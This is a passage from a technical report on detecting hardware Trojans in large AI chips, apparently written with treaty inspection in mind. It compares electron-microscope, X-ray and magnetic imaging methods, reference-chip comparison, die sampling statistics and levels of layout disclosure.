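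Research since then has not automated that last step, so an expert still has to work out the purpose of the whole circuit. Karadağ and colleagues surveyed 77 papers on netlist analysis and found that most deal with the early stages, such as dividing up the gates and naming the blocks. Newer methods use neural networks to recognise blocks, and solvers to prove that a block does what the analyst suspects. Many methods don't work together, because they make incompatible assumptions or need someone to tune them by hand.

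### Why so few results are public

The US government still spends heavily in this area. HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics* lists a $512.2 million budget request for fiscal year 2026 for a programme meant to secure the military's supply of advanced chips. One reason is the cost of the alternative, a government-owned fab. Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry* reports that a later Defense Science Board task force considered such a fab too expensive and advised continued research on tools to defend against supply-chain attacks.

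Neither this programme nor any European government programme appears to have published detection rates for altered chips. The university trial in Bochum remains the best public evidence. Karadağ and colleagues found that only 10% of papers with defence funding or affiliations came with public software or data, compared with 19% of papers without defence or industry ties. They add that even government agencies can't independently verify their contractors' results, because the tools and data are proprietary.

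The secrecy is partly deliberate. In 2005, the Defense Science Board advised the government to protect its detection capabilities closely, because an adversary who understood them could design changes to evade them. It also recommended an annual competition to estimate how well the defences worked.

An international inspectorate would find secrecy harder to maintain. States would want to know how well the check works before relying on it, and any of them might later try to cheat. TRUST's division of roles suggests a compromise in which a separate team alters layouts or chips, keeps the details secret and publishes only the scores. The states would then know the inspectors' detection rate without learning which changes the inspectors had missed.

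## Would the comparison work on a large leading-edge die?

A large AI chip covers about 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area a fab can print in one exposure. Puschner and colleagues spent about 36 hours imaging 0.962 square millimetres of their 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to image a single layer of the large chip. Halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the number of pixels and increase the time to almost 14 years.

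The estimate is rough because the rate depends on the microscope's settings. The team imaged its 65 nm chip three times as fast as the 28 nm one, and its 40 nm chip more slowly than either.

### More cells and more false alarms

A newer die also has many more cells in each square millimetre. Advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to *New X-ray world record*, the Swiss Paul Scherrer Institute's account of its work. At that density, an 800 mm² die would have at least 80 billion transistors. If the average cell has ten transistors, that makes 8 billion cells, each about 0.3 microns across. This is a rough estimate, and the number of standard cells would be lower because memory takes up much of a real die.

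The 28 nm trial took about 0.09 seconds of imaging per cell. With the same number of pixels per cell and the same speed per pixel, imaging the new die would take about 200,000 hours, or 22 years.

False alarms also grow with the number of cells. The original software raised 360 on the 28 nm chip, or one for every 4,100 cells. At the same rate, 8 billion cells would produce about 2 million, and a reviewer spending ten seconds on each would need almost three working years. The via-position method of Dorschel and colleagues has a lower false-alarm rate for working cells, which would reduce the total to about 590,000, or ten months of work. Both estimates assume that images of a leading-edge die would be as clean as those of the 28 nm chip.

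Computing time is a smaller problem. The detection software ran for about four hours on the 28 nm chip, so 8 billion cells would take about 22,000 hours. But different computers can check different cells, so a thousand computers would finish in a day.

### Feature sizes from 7 nm to 2 nm

Node names exaggerate how fast features shrink. A better measure is the contacted gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* gives a pitch of 57 nm for TSMC's 7 nm process, with standard cells 240 nm high. For the 3 nm process, WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* gives 45 nm, or perhaps 47 nm in actual cells. James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* puts the 3 nm pitch 6 nm below the 5 nm pitch, so the 5 nm pitch must be about 51 nm.

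| TSMC process | Contacted gate pitch | Pixels per pitch, at 3.5 nm per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 57 nm | 16 |
| 5 nm | 51 nm | 15 |
| 3 nm | 45 nm | 13 |

Between the 7 nm and 3 nm processes, the gates moved only about a fifth closer together. An image of the 3 nm chip needs about 1.6 times as many pixels to show the same detail. Memory has shrunk even less. James reports that memory cells in N3E, TSMC's cheaper 3 nm process, are no smaller than those in the 5 nm process. For its 2 nm process, TSMC quotes about 38 megabits of memory per square millimetre, so each bit takes up a square about 160 nm on a side.

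An inspectorate that learned to image 7 nm chips well would therefore need to improve only modestly to image 3 nm chips. The step from 28 nm, the smallest node in the published detection tests, to 7 nm is much bigger.

Smaller features also take longer to image. Semiconductor Engineering's *E-Beam Inspection Proves Essential For Advanced Nodes* explains that the operator has to limit the beam current and the field of view to resolve them. A weaker beam knocks out fewer electrons per second, so each pixel needs more time or is noisier.

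### Microscopes with 91 beams

The German company ZEISS sells an SEM, the MultiSEM 706, that scans with 91 beams at once. Each beam has its own detector and produces a small picture, and software joins the pictures into one field of view. ZEISS states that the machine images a square centimetre in about three hours at a pixel size of 3.5 nm. At that rate, one layer of an 800 mm² die would take about 24 hours.

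The company's other figures are similar. ZEISS says imaging a square millimetre at 4 nm per pixel takes less than two minutes, which comes to under 27 hours for the die. In another ZEISS example, the microscope took 1.5 seconds to image a hexagonal field 132 microns wide and 114 microns high on a stripped and polished chip. At that speed, the 71,000 or so fields needed to cover the die would take 30 hours, excluding overlaps and stage movement. At any of these speeds, the region that took 36 hours in the 28 nm trial would take about two minutes.

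To check the wiring as well, the inspector has to image the metal and via layers. If the die has 15 of each, one machine would need about a month. The actual time would be shorter because the upper layers have much wider wires, which can be imaged with larger pixels. Baker and colleagues propose splitting the work between several dies and several microscopes, which could reduce the time to days but would cost more. They also mention that mask-writing machines can have 260,000 beams, but those machines only have to send electrons out, while a microscope must also separate the electrons that return from each beam.

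Faster imaging would still leave the problems of data volume and manual alignment. At one byte per pixel, each layer would produce about 65 terabytes, some 200 times the size of the entire Bochum dataset. In the Bochum method, an operator corrects the alignment by hand on about every fifth tile. A layer with 71,000 tiles would need about 14,000 corrections, so software would have to take over this step.

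ZEISS advertises the microscope for finding built-in backdoors, but its figures cover scanning speed, not how many altered cells an inspector would catch. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a trial on an advanced chip. Much of the work was part of a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, which aimed to analyse 10 nm chips in full with a ZEISS multi-beam microscope.

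DiBattista and colleagues worked from the back of the die. They ground the silicon down to less than 5 microns and used voltage contrast to map the doped wells. They then etched away the remaining silicon with xenon difluoride gas, which stopped at the trench isolation. Finally, they stripped the metal layers one at a time with a beam of argon ions, using the ultraviolet light that each material gives off under the beam to detect when they had reached the next layer.

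The gas also etches away the FinFETs, so an inspector who prepares a die this way can't see the transistors. The isolation and the metal above it survive. The Bochum cell tests mainly use vias and background patterns, so a version of them might still work, but nobody appears to have tried it.

The 10 nm features were close to the limit of the microscope's resolution, although individual vias and the gaps between them were still clear. In the second metal layer, the wires differed so much in brightness that conventional software could hardly trace them, though neural networks looked more promising in early attempts. The ion beam also cut more slowly over some capacitors and left remnants of the layer above, which a comparison would probably flag as differences. DiBattista and colleagues did not test detection with hidden changes, and they report no error rates. The microscope can evidently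 cover a large die in reasonable time, but its detection rate at these nodes is unknown.

### Looking through the die with X-rays

X-rays pass through all the layers of a die, so they can image it without anyone stripping the layers away. Hospitals use X-rays in CT scanners, which calculate a three-dimensional image from pictures taken at many angles. But no existing X-ray lens can focus finely enough to resolve a transistor.

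Ptychography avoids the need for such a lens. It works as follows:

1. A synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, sends a narrow beam through a small spot on the sample.
2. The structures in that spot scatter the X-rays, and a detector records the resulting diffraction pattern.
3. A motor shifts the sample by less than the width of the beam, so that the next spot overlaps the last one, and the detector records another pattern.
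4. After covering a whole grid of spots, a computer searches for the image that would produce all the recorded patterns. The overlaps help because each part of the image has to fit several patterns at once.
5. The operator turns the sample and repeats the process from many angles, and the computer combines the results into a three-dimensional image.

The last step is awkward for a flat die because, when the die is edge-on, the beam would have to pass through several millimetres of silicon. Researchers can cut out a tiny pillar and rotate that instead, which is ordinary tomography. Or they can use laminography, in which the beam strikes the rotating die at a slant. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) gives the angle as 61 degrees from the perpendicular. At that angle, the beam passes through about twice the thickness of the die throughout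 the rotation, so researchers don't have to cut the die.

In 2019, a team from the Paul Scherrer Institute and the University of Southern California used laminography to image a chip with 16 nm FinFETs at a resolution of 18.9 nm. *Chip Scan*, by Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, compares the X-ray images with the chip's GDSII file. Software traced the lowest metal layer in part of the image, and its connections matched the design. The team also replaced a small piece of wiring in the design file with a false pattern, and the software found the mismatch automatically. Moos did the same with cells in the Bochum trial. The X-ray test was a single demonstration with no detection rate, but it covered wiring, which the Bochum trial left out. Holler and colleagues add that the same microscope could detect dopant atoms by the X-rays they emit.

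A different technique gave much finer images. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2024) describes imaging part of a commercial 7 nm chip at a resolution of 4 nm. Earlier images had been blurred because the X-ray beam wobbled slightly during each exposure. The team replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones. Software sorted the short exposures by beam position and added up those that matched, which gave patterns that were sharp and bright enough to use. The sample was a pillar less than 5 microns across, which the team cut from the chip with an ion beam.

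The table shows how long each method would take on a whole die at the speed its makers achieved. The 40-hour figure for the 4 nm image comes from Physics Today (2024).

| Method | Area imaged | Detail | Time taken | Time for 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminography, overview | 300 × 300 microns | 500 nm resolution | 30 hours | 30 years |
| Laminography, close-up | Circle 40 microns across | 19 nm resolution | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
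| Burst ptychography | Pillar under 5 microns across | 4 nm resolution | 40 hours | Over 180,000 years |
| 91-beam SEM | 1 cm² | 3.5 nm pixels | 3 hours per layer | 1 day per layer |

The gap between the X-ray and SEM figures is very large, even though the X-ray figures cover the full depth of each sample and the SEM has to scan each layer separately.

Better X-ray sources will shorten the scan time. Physics Today reports that an upgrade of the Swiss synchrotron could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour, but at that rate the die would still take more than 4,500 years. Holler and colleagues expected that better sources and optics could together raise the usable X-ray flux by a factor of 10,000. They predicted that a microscope could then scan a square millimetre at 50 nm resolution in under 30 hours. Scanning 800 mm² would still take almost three years, at a resolution coarser than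 the gate pitch of a 3 nm chip. Their laminography microscope also takes chips of at most 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, less than a fifth of the area of such a die.

Higher resolution also reduces the depth of field, the thickness that stays in focus. The depth shrinks with the square of the resolution, so an image twice as fine has a quarter of the depth. The team's newer software extends the depth at least tenfold. But Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, concede that X-ray methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They plan to use the chip's regular, layered structure to save time, which should allow fewer measurements and a lower dose of radiation.

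Work from 2026 aims to make X-ray imaging easier to use. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) covers fast nanoscale X-ray tomography in a laboratory, without a synchrotron. *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026), from MoveTheNeedle.news, reports that an AI agent at Argonne National Laboratory steered an X-ray beam across a chip and located the boundary between two regions, using live images to choose each next scan. Finding the right spot can take up much of a visiting team's time at a synchrotron, so such an agent could help an inspector locate a particular block.

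For an inspectorate, X-rays seem best suited to checking SEM results. If an SEM comparison flags a wire on one die, laminography could examine the same place on another die without destroying it.

### How fabs compare wafers with the design

Fabs already inspect wafers during production, mostly to find accidental defects. They use optical tools for most inspections because these tools are fast. Electron-beam tools are much slower, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so fabs keep them for the most critical steps. Even at the speed ZEISS quotes, scanning one layer of a 300 mm wafer would take almost three months.

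Inspection tools built for fabs are also gaining beams. The Dutch company ASML sells a 25-beam system for the 3 nm node and beyond, and advertises up to 15 times the throughput of a single beam for its *HMI eScan 1100*. Averroes' *Top 7 Wafer Inspection Tools For Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) credits the eScan 1100 with finding defects as small as 7 nm. This is weak evidence because it comes from a software company's buying guide, but a tool with even roughly that sensitivity would easily detect a missing via or a cut wire.

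The reference each die is compared with matters more for an inspector. Conventional electron-beam tools compare each die with its neighbours on the wafer, according to PDF Solutions' *DirectScan redefining e-beam inspection for next generation semiconductors*. This works for a speck of dust, which lands on only one die, but it would miss a change that a cheat had drawn into the mask, because the mask prints that change on every die.

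Comparing the wafer with the design file, known as die-to-database inspection, would catch it. *Introduction of a die-to-database verification tool* (Kitamura, Kubota and colleagues, 2005) described a machine that checks the entire printed geometry of a die against its design data. Engineers test such tools by planting defects of known size. One experiment, at the 20 and 14 nm nodes, used defects from 30 nm down to 1 nm.

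A fab may also use the design file to decide where to look. PDF Solutions' software searches the layout for patterns that are likely to fail, and its electron-beam tool inspects only those places. On a product made at 7 nm, the company checked more than 20 billion such places. This saves a lot of time if defects tend to occur at weak points in the design. An inspector can't limit the search this way, because a cheat can put a change anywhere. Aiming the beam only at the vias in the declared layout would reveal a missing via but not an added one.

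Limbecker, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar limit in *A Step Toward Automation in Failure Analysis*. These engineers from the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and from ZEISS cut slice by slice through a small piece of a chip with a known defect, imaged each slice and compared the images with the layout. Neither comparing the slices' average brightness nor measuring their correlation with the layout revealed the defect, because the ordinary differences between silicon and layout were larger than the defect. A pretrained neural network did no better.

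The team succeeded by counting differences only where the layout has a structure. This finds missing metal but ignores metal that isn't in the layout, which is what an inspector looking for an added wire needs to see. They also had to stretch the layout to fit the images, and they warn that too flexible a fit can distort the layout until it matches the defect.

Fabs can image each layer while it is still exposed on the wafer. An inspector could do the same only by working inside the fab during production, with a microscope that the fab does not control.

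### Wiring on the back and stacked dies

The Bochum method depends on having nothing but silicon behind the transistors. Some new processes, including Intel's 18A, put the power wires there. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front of the chip, but it covers the side the inspector needs to see with metal. Lammers reports in Semiconductor Digest that TSMC researchers have gone further and built an experimental circuit from stacked transistors, with contacts and wiring on the back.

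Nobody appears to have published a test of cell comparison on a chip with power wiring on its back. An inspector would first have to strip the metal on the back, imaging each layer before removing it, and then stop within the very thin silicon that remains. These images would also be useful, because the power wires are part of the layout. The doping check may become harder, because such a chip has little silicon left to supply charge.

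Stacking dies can also make their transistors harder to reach. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* reports that TSMC's 2 nm process allows face-to-face and face-to-back stacks. In a face-to-face stack, the wiring of one die meets the wiring of the other, so both sets of transistors lie towards the outside and an inspector can reach them by removing silicon from the top and bottom. In a face-to-back stack, the silicon of one die rests on the wiring of the next, so the inspector has to separate the dies or grind one away.

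The joints between stacked dies need checking too. At the 4.5-micron spacing that Tom's Hardware gives, a square millimetre has room for about 49,000 connections. A layout file for one die does not show which pad on the other die each connection meets, so the maker would have to declare the pairing separately. Otherwise, both dies could pass the comparison even if the stack formed a different circuit from the one intended.

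The simplest remedy is to collect the dies before the maker stacks them. However, Applied Materials' *Process Control for Advanced Packaging* (2026) lists a technique in which the fab bonds whole wafers together and then cuts them into finished stacks. The inspector would then have to take a whole wafer before bonding, because there are no separate dies to collect.

### Imaging part of a die

An inspector who can't image the whole die may image a random part of it. Let f be the fraction imaged and p the chance of recognising a change that lies within it. The inspector then finds any given change with probability fp and misses it with probability 1 − fp. If a cheat has made k changes, scattered independently across the die, the chance of finding at least one is

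1 − (1 − fp)^k

The table gives this chance for p = 0.95.

| Changes on the die | 1% imaged | 10% imaged | 50% imaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.5% | 48% |
| 10 | 9% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 62% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Imaging 1% of an 800 mm² die, or 8 mm², would take about a quarter of an hour per layer on the 91-beam microscope. At the false-alarm rate of the 28 nm trial, the comparison would produce about 20,000 false alarms, which one person could review in a week and a half. If hundreds of changes were scattered across the die, the inspector would very likely find at least one of them, but would almost certainly miss a single change.

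The formula treats f and p alike, so poor recognition lowers the chance of detection as much as poor coverage does. If p is only 0.5, as it was for replaced cells at 28 nm with the original method, the 94% in the table falls to 78%. For look-alike cells, p is close to zero, so more coverage doesn't help. The inspector must also choose the areas at random after the maker has handed over the die, because a maker who knew them beforehand would put the changes elsewhere.

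Real changes are often clustered. Suppose a fab adds a block of matrix-multiplication units that takes up 1% of the die. If the inspector uses the 8 mm² on a single square patch, the patch has only about a 4% chance of touching the block. If the inspector instead scatters about 700 fields of view over the die, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one lands in the block. Scattered fields need more careful alignment, because the inspector has to locate each one in the layout separately.

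For differences of this size, a coarse picture of the entire die works even better. At 100 nm per pixel, an 800 mm² die comes to 80 billion pixels, which an ordinary single-beam SEM would image in 22 hours at one microsecond per pixel. The picture shows the outlines of the blocks and the repeating texture of memory and arithmetic units, which should be enough to expose a different product or an enlarged block. It is too coarse to identify individual gates.

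Random sampling also suits Petrie's scheme, which spreads thousands of licence-checking blocks over the AI chip. Suppose there are 5,000 blocks and a cheat disables half of them by changing one cell in each. If p is 0.95, imaging 0.1% of the die would reveal the fraud about 91% of the time.

Finding a single change in a guarantee processor or another security block calls for imaging the whole block rather than a sample, which is possible because the inspector knows where to look. This makes f equal to 1 and raises the chance of finding one altered cell from about 1% to p. A block of one square millimetre at leading-edge density has about 10 million cells. The 91-beam microscope would need less than two minutes per layer, and a single-beam SEM working at the speed of the 28 nm trial would need about ten days. The software would raise some 2,500 false alarms, which would take about seven hours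 to review. Checking the wiring and the doping is also far more realistic at this scale.

A cheat who expects this will leave the block intact and change something outside it. Cutting one wire could disconnect the block from the circuits it is supposed to control, making it the kind of decoy that Baker and colleagues warn about. The inspector therefore has to trace the wires from the block to the logic that acts on its signals, and check that logic too. The declared layout shows where these wires run and through which layers, so the inspector can image narrow strips along their routes instead of whole layers.

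## Can a trusted reference chip replace the layout file?

An inspector who has no layout file can instead compare a die with a trusted reference chip, known as a golden chip. This works well for confirming that the die is the product named on its declaration, because any genuine copy can serve as the reference, even one bought in a shop. It is weaker for detecting tampering, because two chips from the same fab may carry the same change and would then match.

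### Comparing two dies

The laboratory prepares both dies the same way and images the same layer of each at the same microscope settings. Software aligns the two images and subtracts one from the other. Where the dies match, the brightness cancels. Anything left over is a real difference, a preparation fault or noise, and a person or a program has to decide which.

With a trusted reference chip, the inspector needs neither the layout file nor the maker's notes on how to read it, and has to allow for far fewer of the fab's harmless changes. Metal fill, slots and rounded corners come from the masks, so they appear in the same places on both dies and cancel out when one image is subtracted from the other. But if the maker has revised the masks since producing the reference chip, the subtraction will show many legitimate differences. The method also works on memory and analogue circuits, because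 the software doesn't have to divide the image into standard cells.

With a reference chip, the inspector has to deal with flaws in two images instead of one, because a layout file has no dirt or imaging noise. If dirt spoils one cell in 10,000 on each die, it spoils about two comparisons in 10,000. If both images have equally strong random noise, subtracting one from the other leaves noise about 1.4 times as strong as in either image. The dies also differ slightly because no manufacturing process is perfectly uniform.

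*Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis For Local Fault Injection* (Courbon, 2019) lists typical faults on dies stripped with acid: leftover tungsten, stains, and places where the acid has eaten away part of a transistor. Chips can also differ in brightness when the operator images several in one session, because the microscope applies one contrast setting to all of them. A mismatch between two dies doesn't show which one is at fault, but comparing them with a third often does.

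### Tests with electron microscopes

Courbon, Loubet-Moundi and colleagues (2015), in *SEMBA*, used acid to expose the transistors of a genuine chip and an altered one, then compared SEM images of the two. They report a 100% success rate for Trojans as small as a transistor. Their companion paper, *A High Efficiency Hardware Trojan Detection Technique Based on Fast SEM Imaging* (2015), explains that basic image processing is enough if the reference is a trusted ("golden") chip. If the reference is a design file, the software has to recognise the standard cells and count each type.

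The slides for Courbon's later talk, *From an overview of hardware reverse engineering techniques to the practical evaluation* (2018), describe two chips that are presumably the same ones. They came from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and the Trojan disabled the altered chip when a 32-bit counter reached a certain value. Recognising a 32-bit value takes roughly ten gates, so the change was probably larger than the one-cell changes in the Bochum trial. The test was more realistic than one with edited files or images because the altered chip was real silicon. But if it counts as a single success, the formula from DARPA's TRUST programme would support a detection rate of only about 32%.

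Courbon's 2019 study shows how quickly an ordinary SEM can cover a large die if the pixels are coarse. The chip, a 45 nm design, measured 9.3 by 10.4 mm. Preparation took less than 40 minutes and cost a few dollars, and the microscope then took about 4,500 images in 8.5 hours. Each pixel covered about 65 nm, so a standard cell was 29 pixels high. The study aimed to recognise cells rather than find alterations, but images like these should be enough to confirm which product a die is.

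One exception is a 90 nm chip that Courbon came across. It has a regular pattern of transistors, and the maker turns it into different products by changing only the metal wiring. Two such products would look the same once the acid had removed that wiring.

Researchers at the University of Florida developed a similar method called Trojan Scanner. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues tried it on a smart card chip in *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*. It was a 130 nm chip, 1.5 mm square, according to *Trojan Scanner* (2021), lecture slides by team member Asadi. The team thinned the silicon from the back to one or two microns so that the electron beam could reach the transistors.

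The team had no layout for the chip, so they used a slow, high-quality image as the reference and checked faster, noisier images against it. With a field of view of 100 microns, scanning the whole die takes 52 minutes at 3.2 microseconds per pixel and almost 11 hours at 32 microseconds. They edited changes into the fast images, including swapped gates and added cells.

After aligning the images, the software filters out noise, converts both to black and white, smooths the edges and fills small holes. It then compares small windows x and y from the two images using the structural similarity index:

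SSIM(x, y) = (2μxμy + C1)(2σxy + C2) / ((μx² + μy² + C1)(σx² + σy² + C2))

Here μx and μy are the average brightness of each window, σx² and σy² are the variances, and σxy is the covariance, which measures how closely light and dark areas coincide. C1 and C2 are small constants that keep the formula stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical windows score 1. If both windows show the same pattern but one has twice the brightness and contrast, the score falls to about 0.64. Converting the images to black and white first prevents most such false alarms.

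The software marked the edited places, but noise in the faster images also produced false alarms, mostly spots of a few pixels. The team removed many of these by trimming the edges of every spot, which could also erase a very small real change. Vashistha and colleagues give no detection rate. The reference and suspect images also appear to show the same die, so the test left out the method's main difficulty, which is that two unaltered dies never look exactly alike.

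The team later switched to the layout as the reference. That version describes each cell's outline with a set of numbers, called a Fourier descriptor, and compares it with the outline in the layout. In Asadi's example, it found all four edits (three modified cells and one added cell). No one appears to have published a golden-chip test with an SEM on a leading-edge chip.

### Magnetic images of running chips

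An inspector can also compare running chips without stripping them. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, placed a thin diamond on a chip. Defects in the diamond's crystal glow red under green light, and their response to microwaves depends on the magnetic field. A camera recorded the glow to map the field over an area 3.7 mm across, with pixels of about 6 microns. The field comes mainly from currents in the power wiring, so an added circuit can change the map by drawing extra current.

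A neural network reduced each map to four numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the results into groups without knowing which maps came from altered circuits. In tests with Trojans added to an encryption circuit, the software grouped 87% of the maps correctly on average and left about 10% ungrouped. It was less reliable on a set of simpler circuits with Trojans of various sizes, where it missed 37% of the maps from altered circuits.

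The smallest trigger it detected in the encryption circuit was 0.5% the size of the original logic. On the large AI die in the previous section, with perhaps 8 billion cells, the same share would be 40 million cells. The comparison is loose, because detection depends on how much current the Trojan draws and where, but the method is clearly far less sensitive than an SEM.

Ashok and colleagues also simulated the tampering by reprogramming a single FPGA to act as both the clean and the altered chips. The maps therefore contained no manufacturing variation, which in practice could hide a small Trojan or make an unaltered chip look suspicious. The team left tests on several chips for later work.

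They had also removed the chip's packaging to bring the diamond closer. More recently, *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025) used the same kind of microscope on a packaged iPhone chip, but to locate faults rather than Trojans.

### Which chip can an inspector trust?

Tahghigh and Salmani consider golden references impractical in today's global supply chains, where buyers often have no chip they can trust. An inspectorate could try to create a trusted chip. The table shows which changes three kinds of reference would expose, assuming the images are good enough to reveal them.

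| Form of cheating | Chip verified once against its layout | Chip from a run that both sides watched | Sampled chips compared with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| The masks contain a change from the start | Exposed | Exposed only if inspectors checked the masks | Not exposed |
| The fab switches to altered masks later | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if the sample includes chips from before and after |
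| The fab alters only some chips | Exposed if the sample includes an altered chip | Exposed if the sample includes an altered chip | Exposed if the sample includes both kinds |
| The design itself contains a backdoor | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

Verifying a chip once against its layout gives the strongest reference. The laboratory can take months over it, use its best microscope and recheck doubtful areas on other dies. Since the work destroys the die, the inspector keeps the images as the reference, and both sides can hold a copy. Later inspections need no access to the layout file. But anything the laboratory missed becomes part of the reference. If it failed to notice that some inverters on the verified die were really buffers, every later die with the same swap would pass. The laboratory also has to repeat the work whenever the maker revises the masks.

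Even if both sides watched a production run, someone would still need the layout file. Watching wafers move through a fab does not reveal what is on the masks, so inspectors would have to compare the masks with a layout. Without that comparison, a watched run establishes only that a certain chip came from a certain set of masks. Inspectors could still compare later chips with that one to see whether the fab had switched to a different set. Nobody appears to have published a trial of a watched run.

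An inspector could also record a chip while it is still in trusted hands and compare it with a later recording. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, did this for FPGAs, because SEM images do not show their stored settings. They stopped the chip's clock, varied its supply voltage slightly and scanned it from behind with a laser. The reflected light showed which transistors were on. By comparing snapshots of the original and later configurations, they could detect a change to a single logic gate on chips made at 28 and 20 nm. This would help an inspector check whether anyone had reprogrammed an approved device, but not whether the device could be trusted in the first place.

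The reference can also be part of the chip under inspection. *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) proposes using empty space on the die for a separate circuit that contains every type of standard cell in the design. Because this circuit is small and separate, a tester can try all possible inputs on each cell within seconds. Images of the cells that pass then serve as references for all other cells of their type. An earlier paper on the idea, *Golden Gates* (2019), reports high accuracy on real SEM images.

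With such cells, the inspector would not need a second die or the drawings in the cell library, but would still need a list of which type of cell belongs at each position. The designer also has to add the reference circuit before manufacture, and the method can't distinguish types of cell that look alike.

### A fab that alters only some chips

A fab may prefer to alter only part of its output, so that most sampled chips are clean. Ashok and colleagues note that this requires a second set of masks, which could be worth the cost if the target is valuable enough. For small dies, the fab may not need a second set, because one mask often holds many copies of the die. A security chip of 10 square millimetres might appear about 80 times, and the fab could alter just one of the copies. An inspector can guard against this by taking a die from each position on the mask.

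Comparing sampled chips with one another is well suited to this kind of cheating. If a fab alters a share s of its chips and the inspector compares n of them, chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes both kinds is

1 − s^n − (1 − s)^n

If the fab alters 10% of its chips, a sample of ten includes both altered and unaltered chips 65% of the time, and a sample of 29 does so 95% of the time. The figures are the same if the fab alters 90%. If it alters every chip, the chance is zero. Krachenfels and colleagues likewise note that sorting chips into groups by their electrical behaviour works only if at least one chip in the sample is unaltered.

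Finding no differences in a sample also doesn't show that the rest of the batch is clean. If one chip in a batch of 1,000 were altered, a sample of 80 would miss it 92% of the time. If 35 were altered, the sample would miss all of them about 5% of the time, so a clean sample only makes 36 or more altered chips unlikely. Vashistha and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that 80 clean chips would let a buyer be 95% confident that the other 920 are clean too.

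An inspector can cover more chips by using measurements that leave them intact. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed recording the power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions of a few chips, then taking those chips apart to confirm they are authentic. Statistical tests compare the rest of the batch with the recordings. Ashok and colleagues would first measure all the chips and sort them into groups, then dissect one from each group and compare it with the layout. If the measurements separate clean chips from altered ones, this approach handles a mixed batch better, because the fab can't ensure that only clean chips are dissected.

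Some newer methods test chips without dissecting them. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the power use of microcontrollers they assumed were unaltered, so that it would flag chips whose power use differed. If a fab had put a Trojan in the training chips too, the network would learn the Trojan's power use as normal. Thummala and colleagues intend the method to screen chips before closer examination, not to replace it.

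Infrared cameras could provide a rough visual check of many chips. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, photographed chips through their backs with a lightly modified digital camera, using infrared light that passes through silicon. The chips can stay in the finished product. The images show only large and medium-sized features, so they might reveal an extra block but not an extra gate.

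Any check that destroys chips also depends on who chooses them. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) suggests combining destructive imaging with a cut-and-choose protocol, in which the maker hands over a batch and the inspector then picks some at random to destroy. Courbon suggests using defective dies from the wafer, which costs the maker nothing. That suits a company checking its own supplier. Under a treaty, the fab usually decides which dies count as defective, and it could keep altered dies out of that group.

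## How much of the layout must the inspector hold?

An inspector can find a single changed cell without seeing a drawing of any cell. In the Bochum trial, Puschner and colleagues' software read only each cell's outline and type label from the layout file. An owner who doesn't want to give a rival state a complete design could therefore offer much less. The table lists six levels of disclosure, from most to least.

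| What the owner hands over | What the inspector can check | What the owner reveals on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Full layout file | Cells, wiring, memories, analogue blocks, doping and the design itself | The whole circuit and the cell library |
| Selected layers | The shapes on those layers | The gates or the connections, depending on the layers |
| Cell positions with type labels | Added and replaced cells in the digital areas | The number, size and arrangement of the cells |
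| One security block in full | Everything inside the block | The circuit of that block |
| Coarse floor plan | Which product it is, and whether blocks are missing or enlarged | The size and purpose of the main blocks |
| No file | Whether the die resembles a known chip | Nothing |

The last column covers only the paperwork. The inspector also has the die, and images of it reveal much of the design at every level.

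### The full file, or some of its layers

With the full file, an inspector can run every comparison described so far, and experts can search the design for backdoors. The owner gives up the most at this level, because a rival could copy whole blocks from the file. The file also contains the drawings of the cell library, which often belong to the fab or another supplier, so the designer may not be free to share them. The designer can still keep the hardware description private, and its names and comments make a circuit much easier to understand.

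An owner could also hold back some layers. The inspector needs only the transistor and contact layers to check the cells, and only the metal and via layers to check the wiring. But a cheat who knows which layers the inspector lacks can make changes in those layers. For example, if the owner withholds the top metal layers, someone could disconnect a security block by cutting a long-distance wire there. The owner also has to share layers that are checked together, since an inspector can't check metal fill without the via layers above and below it.

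### Cell positions with type labels

At this level, the owner discloses about as much as the design files in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* contain. The cells in those files have anonymous labels, which don't show whether a cell is a NAND gate or an inverter. The inspector doesn't need to know, because the software checks each cell against others with the same label.

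Suppose a declaration lists 1,000 cells labelled K and 1,000 labelled M. The inspector doesn't know that K is a NAND and M a NOR. If the fab builds a NOR at one of the K positions, that cell looks different from the other 999 labelled K, and the software flags it.

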